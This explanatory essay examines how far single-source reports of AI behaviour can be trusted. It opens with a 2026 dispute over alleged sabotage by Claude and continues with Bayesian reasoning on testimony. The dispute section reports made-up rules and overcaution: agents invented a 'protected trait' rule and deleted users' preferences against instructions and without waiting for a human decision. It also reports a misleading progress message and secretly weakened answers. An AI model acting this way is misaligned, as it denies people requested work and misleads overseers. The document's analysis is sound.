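# How reliable are single-source reports of AI system behaviour?

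## What is a single-source report of AI behaviour?

A single-source report of AI behaviour is an account of something an AI system did that comes from one source, even if many outlets repeat it. The source may be a customer who posts screenshots, a company that discloses a fault in its own product, or the AI system itself when asked to explain what it did. Such reports are hard to check because the relevant records are usually on the user's machine and the developer's servers, and neither party has to share them.

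A dispute from late November 2026 includes nearly every kind of source. Users accused Claude, an AI system made by the American company Anthropic, of sabotaging their work. Anthropic denied this but confirmed that it had secretly weakened some of Claude's answers for two days in June.

### The dispute over Claude

KultureGeek's *Anthropic nie que son IA Claude soit entraînée à saboter le travail* reports that the dispute took off on 24 November with a post by Pietro Schirano, a startup founder who also does contract work for Anthropic. He alleged that Claude models try to sabotage AI research at every stage. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026), he said that when he confronted Claude, it admitted that "it was a mistake" but gave no explanation. He had built an add-on named "DoNotSabotage" that sends his work to rival models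 instead.

Freedom Bunker gives the fullest account of what followed. On Thanksgiving night, a pixel artist who posts as Astropulse published two grids of sprites, the small images used in video games. A model that Claude had helped him build was still producing broken sprites after 24,000 training steps, while one built with Google's Gemini 4 Neon produced clean ones after 4,000. He said Claude had ignored his instructions, slowed his training runs and given the model too few high-resolution examples, while the tests passed.

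Jake Kozloski, who runs the AI matchmaking company Keeper, had asked Neon to audit Keeper's code "for subtle sabotage by Anthropic models". Neon reported that Claude had added rules to ignore members' stated skin-tone preferences and had "intentionally sabotaged" a model that estimates IQ. Hours later Kozloski published a timeline that his engineer had pulled from Claude's work logs, Slack messages and the code history. Neon wrote the summary, and four redacted exhibits came with it.

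According to Kozloski, an engineer told Claude on 15 October to test every preference about looks that members list. On 20 October Keeper's machine-learning lead said to keep each one unless it hurt accuracy, and Claude agreed. An hour later, one of Claude's helper agents (AI systems that act through tools, for instance by editing files or sending messages) labelled ethnicity a "protected trait" and set it aside. Half an hour later, another helper did the same with skin tone. On 22 October Claude told the engineer that skin-tone preferences would stay. Claude's review agent then recommended that a human decide, but the agent fixing the code deleted the preferences anyway. On 19 November Claude drafted a message telling the lead that every preference was in, and eleven minutes later noted that one in seven sampled members had no usable looks preferences left.

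By Keeper's count, about 6.5% of the members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely. Someone who had asked for "light skin and blue eyes" lost the preference for blue eyes as well as the one for light skin.

Crémieux, one of two people Kozloski invited to check the logs, objected to the word "silently". Claude had told the engineer on 22 October that "the fix drops those preferences", and the summary for code review had one line about the change. Kozloski answered that only an automated bot, and no human, had read every line of that code, that the company ships about a million lines a week, and that nobody had asked for the rule. They agree on most of what the logs contain but disagree about whether a notice that nobody read counts as telling someone.

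Other users also ran audits. A developer who posts as Wappy had Neon examine 40 days of Claude's work, and it classed 142 of 413 code changes as "security theater". His prompt had asked for "unnecessary guardrails, arbitrary blocks, and nonsense". Youssof Al Toukhi, who makes mobile games, blamed Claude for 58 unwanted policies in his game, though his own audit attributed only about 40 of them to AI agents. These audits have the same flaw as Keeper's, because the user had told the auditor what to look for. None of the accounts mentions running the same prompt on code that Claude had never touched, and without that comparison nobody knows how much "sabotage" Neon would find in ordinary human work.

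Users also reported confessions from Claude. Schirano described one, and another user pressed Claude about the Keeper story until it wrote, "That was sabotage of that user, full stop", adding that it could not "confirm or rule out a motive". Drew Breunig, founder of the company Cmpnd, argued in a blog post that pressing a model for a confession proves nothing. Punto Informatico's *Claude sabota il lavoro degli utenti?* paraphrases him as saying that a model almost always apologises after a long and disappointing session, even when it made the right choice. An apology is therefore weak evidence that the model did something wrong. But Breunig also held that Anthropic had lost the trust of people working at the forefront of AI.

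Edwin Arbus of Anthropic's communications team replied late on Friday 27 November that "Claude has not been trained to sabotage work." He attributed some of the complaints to what the company calls overcaution, in which Claude makes up rules for itself during a long task and keeps following them after they stop being useful. Anthropic had seen this in several models and in its internal work. It recommends asking Claude to review its rules and drop the unneeded ones, and it promised a correction in future models without giving a date, according to Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026). Arbus also disputed Astropulse's comparison, saying that the Neon session "was started on top of Claude", and asked for the session IDs. If he is right, the two grids don't come from two fresh attempts at the same job.

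In the same post he confirmed the June episode. When Anthropic released its model Fable 5 on 9 June, the launch post listed safeguards for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs). Users were notified when any of these intervened. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, a forum analysis, pointed out that another category appeared only in the system card, the long technical document that accompanies a release. It covered requests aimed at developing frontier language models, and users would not be notified when it intervened. Anthropic altered prompts, adjusted the model's internal activations or applied small amounts of extra training to make the answers less effective. According to the card, as quoted by Willison (2026), this affected about 0.03% of traffic, in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Researchers called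 it secret sabotage, and on 10 June Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible.

Part of that policy survives in another form. Anthropic acknowledges that it held back certain AI-research skills when training Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, including optimising code for AI chips and improving language-model architectures. It says this limits what the model can do and does not secretly spoil answers. The distinction affects what to expect in a log, though some users may consider it minor. A model that lacks a skill does poor work wherever that skill is needed, while a hidden safeguard affects only the requests it flags.

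### Sources and relays

Kozloski, Schirano, Astropulse and Anthropic are sources, since each reports something they observed or did. Most of the articles about them come from relays, which are outlets, databases or posts that pass on a report without adding first-hand observation. Realtid's *Användare hävdar att Claude försöker sabotera* in Swedish, Playtech's *AI-ul Claude ar strica intenționat munca utilizatorilor, dar Anthropic neagă categoric* in Romanian and RBC-Ukraine's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила* in Ukrainian all retell the dispute and credit the American news site TechCrunch. TechCrunch was itself passing on what users and Arbus had posted, so the versions in all four languages trace back to the same set of posts.

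Relays also lose detail. Realtid describes Schirano as a former contractor for Anthropic, while KultureGeek describes him as a current one, a difference that affects what he risked by speaking. Mint's *Anthropic reacts as Claude accused of altering AI matchmaking startup's code* presents Keeper's 6.5% as a share of members in general, but Keeper had counted only those who described the looks they wanted. One relay, Barlark's *Anthropic Insists Claude Is Not Sabotaging Work, Merely Enforcing Its Own Rules* (2026), carries the byline "claude-sonnet-5-5", the name of a Claude model.

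Evidence corroborates a report when it supports the report and did not come from the first source. Keeper's exhibits make Kozloski's story far more detailed and easier to check, but Keeper selected and redacted them, so on their own they don't corroborate it. Anthropic's records of the same sessions would corroborate it, and so would an outsider's reading of the complete originals. Kozloski has offered to share his screen live with independent researchers, which counts in his favour.

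The June limits look better supported, because Anthropic's June system card and its spokesman's account in November match. Both are self-reports, meaning accounts that a person, company or AI system gives of its own conduct. A self-report is called a developer account when the company that built a system describes that system's behaviour. It would still be odd to doubt that the limits existed, because Anthropic had every reason to deny them if it could. That reasoning does not extend to the 0.03% figure, which is Anthropic's own estimate.

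### What happened, what produced it, and why

A report of misbehaviour may include an event claim (that something happened), a cause claim (that a particular thing produced it) and a motive claim (that someone or something intended it). People tend to make all three claims at once, as in "Claude intentionally sabotaged our model."

Users can be right that an AI system has got worse but wrong about why. In August and September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers were getting worse, and some suspected Anthropic of throttling it. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the company confirmed the decline, traced it to three separate infrastructure faults and denied ever having reduced quality on purpose. In April 2026, users complained about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and some theorised that the company was saving money or diverting computing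 power to a newer model. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported these theories alongside Anthropic's denial. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reported that by 24 April, about a week after that denial appeared, the company had conceded the decline and blamed engineering missteps. Users were right about the decline both times, but the public has mainly Anthropic's word for what caused it and that it was not deliberate.

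Keeper's claim about what happened is well supported. Kozloski published the code that hard-codes skin tone as a protected field, a test that shows a member's preference disappearing, and a change record that lists Claude Opus 5.5 as co-author. If these are genuine and complete, software that Claude helped write discarded preferences that Keeper had told it to keep. Anthropic has not disputed this in the published accounts. The claim about the IQ model is much weaker because Kozloski had not released the logs behind it.

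The cause is less certain. A hidden safeguard like June's fits poorly, since matchmaking preferences have little to do with frontier language-model development. The training limits on Fable 5.2 also fit poorly, because Soha's *Điều Anthropic thừa nhận về Claude* reports that Arbus named Opus 5.5 as a model without those changes. Overcaution does match the timeline, in which a helper agent makes up a rule, other agents enforce it and a later agent copies it into a new task. But Anthropic supplied that explanation, and calling the behaviour overcaution does not yet explain what in the model's training produces it.

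Complaints about AI research have more possible explanations, because the training limits could also be a cause. Kowalski (2026) reports in *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* that Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests, a figure he attributes to Anthropic's system card. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A user whose research job ended that way might well suspect obstruction, but the figure alone doesn't show whether the cause was a trained limit, excessive caution or plain failure.

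The two sides of the dispute over motive are partly talking about different things. Arbus's denial that Anthropic trained Claude to sabotage work concerns the company's intentions, while Kozloski's accusation that Claude imposed an ideology concerns the model. The denial could be true even if Claude did what Kozloski describes. His logs do contain a phrase that sounds like a moral judgement ("protected trait"), but the same rule also rejected preferences for features that Keeper's model doesn't track, such as freckles, which no ideology explains. Nobody disputes the June limits, but accounts of the reasons for them vary. Infobae, citing Wired, reports that the aim was to keep competitors from building rival systems with Fable 5. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company also wanted to keep foreign adversaries from eroding an American lead. Willison found mentions of "recursive self-improvement",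 the prospect of AI systems speeding up their own development.

By 29 November Astropulse was still "collecting a packet" of evidence for Anthropic, and Schirano had accepted an invitation to talk with the company.

### Who can witness an AI system's conduct

Users see their requests and the responses. Those who keep records can see much more. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files for the complaint she filed in April, according to VentureBeat. But no user can see how the developer trained the model, or whether a hidden filter altered a request before it reached the model. The users affected in June would have noticed only a weaker answer. A public accusation brings a user attention and perhaps a quicker fix, and it can shift blame for code that nobody reviewed. It also has drawbacks for the user: Kozloski exposed his company's review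 practices and drew ridicule for its product, and Schirano accused a firm that his LinkedIn profile lists as a client.

The developer knows how it trained the model and which safeguards are running, and can look for a fault across many customers at once. Even so, Anthropic's internal checks in 2025 missed the three faults until users complained. Admitting a fault can drive customers away, which gives the developer a reason to deny it, but an alarming disclosure can also advertise how powerful a product is. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* describes how some researchers suspected marketing when Anthropic reported in 2025 that hackers had used Claude to automate cyberattacks. Marcus's *Three reactions to Anthropics’s latest apologia* collects similar suspicions about a later disclosure, including the charge that it was a publicity stunt.

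An insider is an employee or contractor who speaks without the company's approval. Insiders are the witnesses best placed to settle a claim about the company's motive, because they may have been in the meeting where someone made the decision. They may lose their job or be sued for speaking, which discourages them from making things up, but a grievance or a stake in a rival can give them a reason to lie. One employee also sees only part of a large organisation. The published accounts of the November dispute quote no insiders.

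The AI system can draw on any text in its context, which may include the transcript, the stored record of its inputs, outputs and tool calls. It cannot observe its own training from outside. The Claude that called Keeper's case "sabotage" was answering a user who had brought it the story, so its verdict was closer to a reader's opinion than to testimony. It has no job or reputation to protect, but if Breunig is right, it tends to agree with whoever is upset.

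Outside investigators have less at stake than the developer, but they usually see only what the developer agrees to show them. When METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic gave it the unredacted report, a draft of an internal review and sample data from its alignment tests. METR tried to mark every place where its conclusions drew on non-public evidence, so that readers could tell what they had to take on trust. An investigator's reputation suffers if it misses something, but the developer may refuse it access next time if its verdict is harsh.

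Clauday's *UK AISI Tested Whether Claude Models Sabotage Safety Research* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute gave four Claude variants safety-research tasks with an opportunity to undermine them quietly, and none did so unprompted. When the testers started a model off partway through an act of sabotage, Mythos Preview continued 7% of the time. All four models predate Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, and the tasks were safety research, so the result is weak evidence about how Claude would handle a matchmaking company's code. During the dispute, Guillaume Verdon, who posts as Beff Jezos, asked Anthropic for third-party audits of Claude's work on machine-learning research, but the accounts published by 29 November mention no such audits.

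## How much should one report change a belief, and when does a second one help?

How far a report should move a belief depends on two quantities. The prior probability is how likely the claim was before the report arrived. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, which goes back to the eighteenth-century English minister Thomas Bayes, combines them. It is simplest in odds, where a probability of 1/3 becomes odds of 1 to 2:

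odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

### One report from a million users

Suppose an AI system has 1,000,000 users, and in one month 10 of them suffer a particular failure: an agent secretly deletes part of their work. Half of the 10 report it. Among everyone else, 1 user in 100,000 mistakes an ordinary bug for this failure and reports that. (The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.)

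| | Report the failure | Stay silent | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suffered it | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Did not suffer it | about 10 | about 999,980 | 999,990 |

A reader who knows only that a report is one of these 15 should give it a probability of 5 in 15, or 1/3.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer. Before anyone posted, the odds that a given user had experienced the failure were 10 to 999,990, or roughly 1 to 100,000. An affected user reports it with probability 1/2 and an unaffected one with probability 1/100,000, so the likelihood ratio is 50,000. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives odds of about 1 to 2 that a user who reports the failure experienced it.

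False reports outnumber true ones here because there are about 100,000 unaffected users for every affected one. This happens even though a likelihood ratio of 50,000 is very high, and most people would call a witness who raises a false alarm once in 100,000 chances excellent. If 1,000 users had suffered the failure and the witnesses were no more reliable, there would be 500 true reports against the same 10 false ones, and a given report would be 98% likely to be true.

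The number of users affects whether any report appears, but not the 1/3 probability that a given report is true. Among companies with 100 users and the same rates, only about one in 670 would see any report that month, while with a million users somebody is practically certain to post. Readers then see the posts but not the 999,985 users who had nothing to post about. If false reports spread twice as widely as true ones, the probability that a report reaching the reader is true falls from 1/3 to 1/5.

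Many readers care less about one user's session than about whether the failure exists at all, and a single post is even weaker evidence on that question. Without the failure, a million users would still produce about 10 reports, and the chance of getting none would be about 1 in 22,000. So a reader who would have seen a viral accusation either way learns almost nothing from it. The number of reports is more useful, because the failure raises the expected number from 10 to 15, and a count of exactly 15 is about three times as probable if the failure exists. But the reader can only use the count this way if they know the rate of false alarms quite precisely. If a widely read accusation raises that rate from 1 to 1.5 in 100,000, the expected number is 15 even without the failure.

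A report is worth much more when there was already a reason to look at that user. Suppose the developer's monitoring had narrowed the problem to 100 sessions, one of which contained the failure. A report from one of those 100 users would bring the odds to about 500 to 1.

### Rare events and fallible witnesses

Eighteenth-century philosophers debated the same problem with reports of miracles. In "Of Miracles" (1748), David Hume argued that testimony cannot establish a miracle unless its falsehood would be "more miraculous" than the event it reports (quoted in Millican 2025, *Weighing Up Hume on Miracles*). Millican reads Hume as holding that experience is the only rational test of testimony, including experience of how often witnesses err and what sorts of things happen.

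Taken literally, the maxim compares how rare the event is with how rare a false report is. In the example the two are equal, since 10 users in a million suffer the failure and about 10 report it falsely. But this comparison leaves out the half of affected users who never report it. In *Hume's Abject Failure*, the philosopher of science John Earman restates the maxim with a term for how likely a real witness is to testify. He puts this close to certainty for a religious enthusiast, who would "shout it to the world". Software users are less forthcoming, so including the term lowers the odds that a report is true from even to 1 to 2.

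Early editions of Hume's essay went further, holding that no testimony for a miracle could possibly amount to a probability. In 1768 he softened this to the claim that none ever had. Earman argues that the stronger version is false. A careful enough witness can overcome any prior probability above zero. If the users in the example raised a false alarm only once in a million, there would be 5 true reports for each false one, so a given report would probably be true. But any fallible witness could still tell some story too improbable to accept on their word alone.

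Richard Price, the minister who prepared Bayes's essay for publication, wrote roughly half of it himself and took on the work partly to refute Hume, according to *Richard Price, the First Bayesian* (Stigler, 2018). Price thought Hume had made a more basic mistake in assuming that improbability in itself weakens testimony. His best example is a lottery. Suppose there are 1,000 tickets, and a witness who misreports one draw in ten announces that ticket 79 has won. The prior probability of that was 1 in 1,000, yet the probability that she is right is 0.9, because when she errs she might name any of 999 wrong tickets and so very seldom names 79 by mistake.

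The French mathematician Laplace worked through both this case and one in which Price's claim fails. In the second case, an urn holds one white ball and 999 black ones, and the same witness, with the same error rate, reports that someone has drawn the white one. The probability that she is right is only 1 in 112, because all her mistakes about black balls are reports of "white" instead of being spread over hundreds of wrong answers.

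The million users are like the witness at the urn, because many ordinary bugs can lead them to the same accusation. The details of a report can be more like the lottery. If a user says that the agent removed a table called "invoices_2019" at 14:07, an honest mistake is unlikely to have produced exactly that name and time, since a confused user could have named thousands of others. This is a reason to believe a report's claim about the event, such as that a particular file is gone, more readily than its claim about the cause or motive, since many different mistakes could lead a user to say "the AI sabotaged me".

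Price's result also assumes that the witness has no stake in the answer. Laplace pointed out that it fails if she has bet on 79 and is tempted to announce it. In the extreme case, where she names 79 every time she misreports, the probability drops to 1 in 112, the same as with the urn. An auditor told to find sabotage is similar, because its errors will also tend to favour one answer.

### Trust without a track record

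Hume and Price both suppose that the reader knows roughly how often the witness errs. With an anonymous post, the reader usually doesn't.

Philosophers disagree about what a hearer in that position may believe. According to Gelfert's *Testimony* (2018), most on either side count testimony as an important source of knowledge, and they disagree about how and when people learn from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes the two camps. Reductionists, including Hume and more recently Elizabeth Fricker, hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that these reasons must not rest on more testimony. Non-reductionists, including Thomas Reid and C. A. J. Coady, hold that a hearer may believe what someone says unless there is a reason for doubt. According to Metanexus' *The Epistemology of Testimony*, Coady ranks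 testimony with perception and memory as a source of knowledge that needs no deeper justification.

A reader who trusts by default and believes all 15 reports in the example will be wrong about 10 of them. Reductionists have long objected that default trust makes people gullible, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a random blogger on an arbitrary website. Coady's side can answer that the presumption of trust no longer holds if most reports of this kind are mistaken, because that is a reason for doubt. That seems right, but it only helps someone who knows the figures. Everyone else sees a sensible person with no reason to lie, and that description is accurate even for the 10 reporters who are wrong.

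The reductionist has a different difficulty, which is finding reasons that don't rest on testimony. The example needs three rates: how often the failure occurs, how often affected users report it, and how often others misreport it. In practice, a reader would learn these from the developer or from somebody's survey, which is more testimony. Coady raised the same objection about testimony in general, that checking one person's word usually means relying on another's, and that nobody has time to verify much personally. Strictly applied, Fricker's standard would require the reader to reproduce the failure. This is sometimes worth doing, but few people who read a post about a software fault can do it.

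Some philosophers take a middle position, in which the hearer needs only modest reasons as long as the speaker is reliable. The example is a problem for this position too, because "reliable" can mean either that a speaker rarely raises false alarms or that the speaker's reports are usually right. These users almost never raise a false alarm, but when one of them does report this failure, the report is usually wrong. If rarely raising false alarms were enough to count as reliable, this position would justify believing a claim that is probably false.

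Much of the disagreement between Reid and Fricker goes away if the hearer considers how likely the claim is before considering the speaker. The standard objection to Fricker's view is that a traveller who asks a stranger for directions seems entitled to believe that the hotel is three blocks away. That claim is unremarkable, so it needs little support. "My agent crashed" is also unremarkable, and Reid's default of trusting the speaker works well enough for it. It is much less likely from the start that an AI system secretly destroyed someone's work, so Fricker is right to want more than the user's word for that.

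### A second reporter

Suppose a colleague of the first user looks at the same session and also reports that the agent secretly deleted work. If her report is independent of his and just as good, it multiplies the odds that the failure happened by 50,000 again, raising them from 1:2 to 25,000:1.

Two reports are independent if they have no common cause of error, so that one being wrong does not make the other more likely to be wrong. This is hard to arrange. If the first user mistook an ordinary bug for sabotage, his colleague may well make the same mistake when she looks at the same bug. She would do better to examine something else, such as the server's log of which program issued the delete command.

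Her report is weaker evidence if she has already read his post. Suppose that, with his accusation in mind, she would agree with it 90% of the time if it were true and 45% of the time if the cause were an ordinary bug. The likelihood ratio of her report is then 2, so it raises the probability that the accusation is true from 1/3 to 1/2. This is a much smaller increase than most people expect from a second witness.

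In 1838 the English mathematician Charles Babbage argued against Hume that enough independent witnesses can overcome any improbability, provided each tells the truth more often than not. Earman shows that less reliable witnesses can do this too. If each of N independent witnesses would testify with probability p when the event happened and q when it didn't, their combined testimony multiplies the odds that it happened by (p/q) to the power N, so p only has to be larger than q. For example, when witnesses each testify 20% of the time if the event is real and 10% if it isn't, each testimony doubles the odds, and enough of them will be convincing.

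But when witnesses differ, further reports can bring the probability close to certainty only if their ratios don't fall towards 1 too quickly, and imitators' ratios tend to do so. For example, the second reporter might have a ratio of 2, the next, who has read two posts, 1.5, and the one after that 1.25, with the excess over 1 halving each time. The product of these ratios never exceeds about 4.8, so even an endless series of such reporters could raise the probability from 1/3 to only about 70%.

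An outlet that repeats a story without checking it has a likelihood ratio of 1, because it would have carried the story whether or not it was true. The Swedish, Romanian and Ukrainian articles about Claude are examples. An outlet adds evidence if it asks for the logs and would have dropped the story had they not supported it. Hume discussed the argument that testimony weakens with each link in a chain of witnesses until nothing is left, and replied that printers and copyists are faithful enough to prevent this. A faithful copy of a news story preserves whatever evidential value the original had but adds none.

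Reports from strangers about their own sessions concern different events. If someone else also lost files, that doesn't directly show what happened to the first user, but it can show that the failure occurs somewhere, which makes his report more believable. Earman finds that witnesses to different events strengthen the case that at least one of the events happened, if the witnesses are independent and minimally reliable and if one such event makes another more likely. A fault in widely used software meets the last condition. Independence is the condition that usually fails. Earman isn't persuaded by the many people who report that aliens abducted them and draw similar pictures of their captors, because he thinks the resemblance comes from television and other media. People who file bug reports can similarly pick up a term like "sabotage" from earlier reports.

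Several users in the November dispute sought a second opinion by having Google's Neon audit Claude's work. Agreement between AI systems can be weaker evidence than the number of systems suggests, because they may make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured this effect in language models that grade the output of other systems. Among ten such judges, the average correlation between errors was 0.21, which left the ten with about as much statistical information as 3.5 independent judges. A standard formula for correlated measurements gives the same figure: 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5. By that formula, no number of judges with this correlation would be worth more than about 4.8 independent ones.

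Hossain and colleagues found even stronger dependence among the most accurate frontier models, including models from different companies. So choosing more accurate judges, or judges from different companies, does not remove the dependence. In up to 28% of their comparisons, an analyst who ignored the shared errors would have declared one system significantly better when the corrected analysis did not support that conclusion.

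*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows how this happens when a model marks other models' answers. The judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer itself. Judges therefore overrated models weaker than themselves, most of all models from the same provider. Other kinds of AI judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another type of automated grader and found that their errors overlapped. One of the graders may read scope and negation too literally, but language models explicitly told to heed both still made nearly all of that grader's confident errors. The study could not separate several possible reasons for the overlap, including shared training and unclear marking conventions.

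This evidence is about grading, not audits of code for sabotage, so the exact figures don't carry over. Still, someone who asks a second model to confirm Neon's verdict on Claude should expect a likelihood ratio much closer to 2 than to 50,000, particularly if both models get the same prompt.

### Curveball

A well-documented case of one source being mistaken for several comes from intelligence work. In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons, largely because they believed it was making them in mobile factories. The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) found that this belief came almost entirely from one Iraqi chemical engineer, codenamed Curveball, who had made up his account.

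Curveball was talking to a foreign intelligence service, which refused to let the Americans question him. It passed his statements to Defense HUMINT, the Pentagon's service for human sources, which sent out almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. Defense HUMINT made no attempt to check him. One of its officials told the WMD Commission that it was only a "conduit" and that judging the information was the analysts' job. But its reports still reached readers with the authority of an intelligence service.

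The October 2002 estimate attributed the mobile factories to "multiple sensitive sources". Besides Curveball, three people had mentioned such facilities, in one report each. One of them took his statement back a year later. Another had come through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group. Defense HUMINT had warned in May 2002 that he was a fabricator, but it never recalled his report, and within months analysts were using the report again. That left one report from one further source. A CIA division chief who had heard doubts about Curveball thought little of them at first because he assumed there was plenty of other evidence, and he told the Commission he could not imagine that Curveball was "it".

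CIA analysts had reasons to believe Curveball. His descriptions were detailed and technically sound, American contractors had replicated his design and found that it worked, and satellite images confirmed that buildings he described were there. This evidence does little to distinguish the truth from a competent lie, because a chemical engineer inventing a mobile factory would also invent one that worked and set the story in places he knew. At a meeting in December 2002, a CIA officer similarly argued that the supposed corroboration showed only that Curveball had been to the location, and that he could have taken some of his knowledge from public sources. The analyst on the other side answered that the officer did not know his reporting well enough to judge it.

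They also had evidence against him. Images of one site showed a wall across the path that he said the trailers used. Analysts speculated that the Iraqis had put up a temporary structure to deceive satellites. This was not absurd, since Iraq had deceived inspectors before, but it meant that images could support Curveball's story about the factories but not weaken it.

People and records outside his control exposed him. His former supervisors said his office had fired him in 1995, the year he claimed it had begun the secret programme. He had described an accident in 1998 that killed 12 workers, but relatives said he was abroad at the time, and travel records later confirmed that he was. When the CIA finally questioned him in March 2004, he could not explain the wall.

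A model from the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), helps explain why almost 100 reports from one man seemed so strong. In the model, a reliable source tells the truth and an unreliable one answers at random, and the hearer doesn't know which kind a source is. Suppose the hearer initially gives the claim a 10% probability, the source has an even chance of being reliable, and an unreliable source makes the claim 10% of the time. One report raises the probability to 55%. A report from a second, independent source of the same kind raises it to 93%. Their agreement also raises the hearer's trust in each source from 50% to 85%, because two unreliable sources would rarely both make the claim.

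In this model, two reports from the same source are nearly as good and bring the claim to 92%. Bovens and Hartmann found cases in which repeated reports from one source beat reports from different ones. These results would support the analysts only if an unreliable source answered afresh each time. A fabricator sticks to his story, so the second report is certain once he has made the first, and the claim stays at 55% however often he repeats it. Likewise, if the first of the million users posts again the next day, more emphatically, the probability remains 1/3.

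In the same model, a single report of a very rare failure can lower the hearer's trust in the source. This happens when the claim is less likely to be true than an unreliable source is to make it. The first person to report something extraordinary will therefore be trusted less, even if the report is true.

A dispute within the Curveball affair shows how hard it can be to corroborate an honest account. The division chief said he had warned John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, shortly before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the factories to the United Nations in February 2003. McLaughlin remembered no such meeting and said he would never have let doubtful material through. Two of the division chief's colleagues recalled him telling them about the conversation. Their memories make it less likely that he invented it later, but they knew about the conversation only from him.

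### When everyone agrees

Independent agreement strengthens a claim, but unanimity should sometimes make a reader suspicious. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analysed police line-ups, in which a witness tries to pick the culprit out of a group. Drawing on earlier experiments, they assumed that a witness picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They also assumed a 1% chance that the line-up itself is flawed, for instance because only the suspect fits the description, in which case each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not.

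If the probability of guilt starts at 50%, one identification raises it to about 79% in this model, and three unanimous ones raise it to about 94%. Beyond three, the probability falls, reaching about 59% with ten. Witnesses at an unbiased line-up fail to identify a guilty suspect nearly half the time, so ten out of ten would be extremely unlikely. A biased line-up explains that result much better, and identifications from one are not evidence of guilt. If 1 line-up in 10,000 is biased, the probability peaks at five witnesses, and it is still lower with ten than with three.

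Gunn and colleagues connect this with a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant if all its judges voted to convict. Ordinary capital cases had 23 judges. In the line-up model, 23 unanimous witnesses would leave guilt barely more likely than not.

The effect occurs only if the hidden fault affects all the witnesses together and honest witnesses fairly often fail to pick out a guilty suspect. The first condition is an assumption of the model, since real police might run some line-ups properly and others not. If honest witnesses picked out a guilty suspect 95% of the time, unanimity would not be surprising and each further identification would strengthen the case. Reports of AI failures often meet both conditions. In the example, only half of the affected users speak up. If a journalist contacted 20 customers who had probably suffered the failure and all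 20 volunteered the same story, it would be worth looking for a shared cause, such as a viral post or a leading question. Similarly, if ten audits by AI models with the same prompt all find sabotage, it becomes more and more likely that the prompt would produce that finding whatever was being audited.

Long before anyone could calculate how much a report should change a belief, lawmakers dealt with weak testimony by requiring more than one witness. Deuteronomy requires two or three witnesses for a conviction, and later Roman law had a similar rule, known as *testis unus, testis nullus* ("one witness is no witness"). The United States Constitution still requires two witnesses to the same overt act, or a confession in open court, for a conviction of treason.

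Requiring a second witness protects people from a single liar or a single honest mistake, and it forces accusers to look for more evidence before they ruin somebody. In the example it gives the right result, since a lone report is false two times in three. But the rule counts witnesses without considering how reliable or independent they are. It would reject one careful observer with complete records and accept two people who had read the same post, although the second of them only brings the probability to 1/2. It also fails when only one witness was possible. This is a familiar complaint about its use for crimes committed in private, and it applies to most sessions with an AI system, where the user is alone. Applied strictly, the rule would throw out the 5 true reports together with the 10 false ones.

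Scots criminal law has long had a more flexible version of the rule, which requires corroboration of the essential facts but accepts physical or circumstantial evidence in place of a second witness. This suits software better, because a user with no other witness can often produce a log. The rule also concerns convictions. A 1/3 chance that an agent is deleting people's work may be more than enough reason to investigate, even though it is a poor basis for declaring the developer guilty.

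## How often are single witnesses and self-reports wrong?

The rates in the million-user example were invented. For other kinds of testimony, researchers have measured error rates by later comparing what people said with a better record, such as a phone's usage log or eighteen years of medical literature. These rates vary widely, partly because some witnesses are more reliable than others and partly because researchers have counted different things as errors.

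### Witnesses at police line-ups

In a line-up, police place one suspect among several fillers, people they know to be innocent, so a witness who picks a filler is certainly wrong. *On the possible advantages of combining small lineups with instructions that discourage guessing-based selection* cites a field study of 1,039 real line-ups in which about 40% of all identifications were of fillers. Many of these witnesses seem to have guessed, even though a wrong choice could send somebody to prison.

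Some witnesses who guessed must also have picked the suspect. Suppose each line-up had six people and the guesses were spread evenly among them. Then for every 40 guesses that picked one of the five fillers, about 8 would pick the suspect. Police don't charge fillers, so out of every 100 identifications, a court would hear about only the 60 that picked the suspect. About 8 of those 60, or 13%, would be guesses, though some of the suspects picked this way would be guilty.

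Laboratory studies can stage line-ups without the culprit, where the right answer is to pick nobody. *Eyewitness Lineup Identity (ELI) database*, a collection of crime videos and mugshots for such research, estimates the risk to an innocent suspect at 4.9% in a line-up of six and 3.4% in a line-up of twelve. These figures are the rate of wrong picks divided by the number of people in the line-up, so about 29% of witnesses picked someone from the line-up of six and about 41% from the line-up of twelve. Most of these wrong picks were of fillers, the people in a line-up who are not suspects. Gunn and colleagues assumed that witnesses pick an innocent suspect about 13% of the time and a guilty one 52% of the time, which gives an identification a likelihood ratio of 4. Replacing their 13% with 4.9% raises the ratio to about 11.

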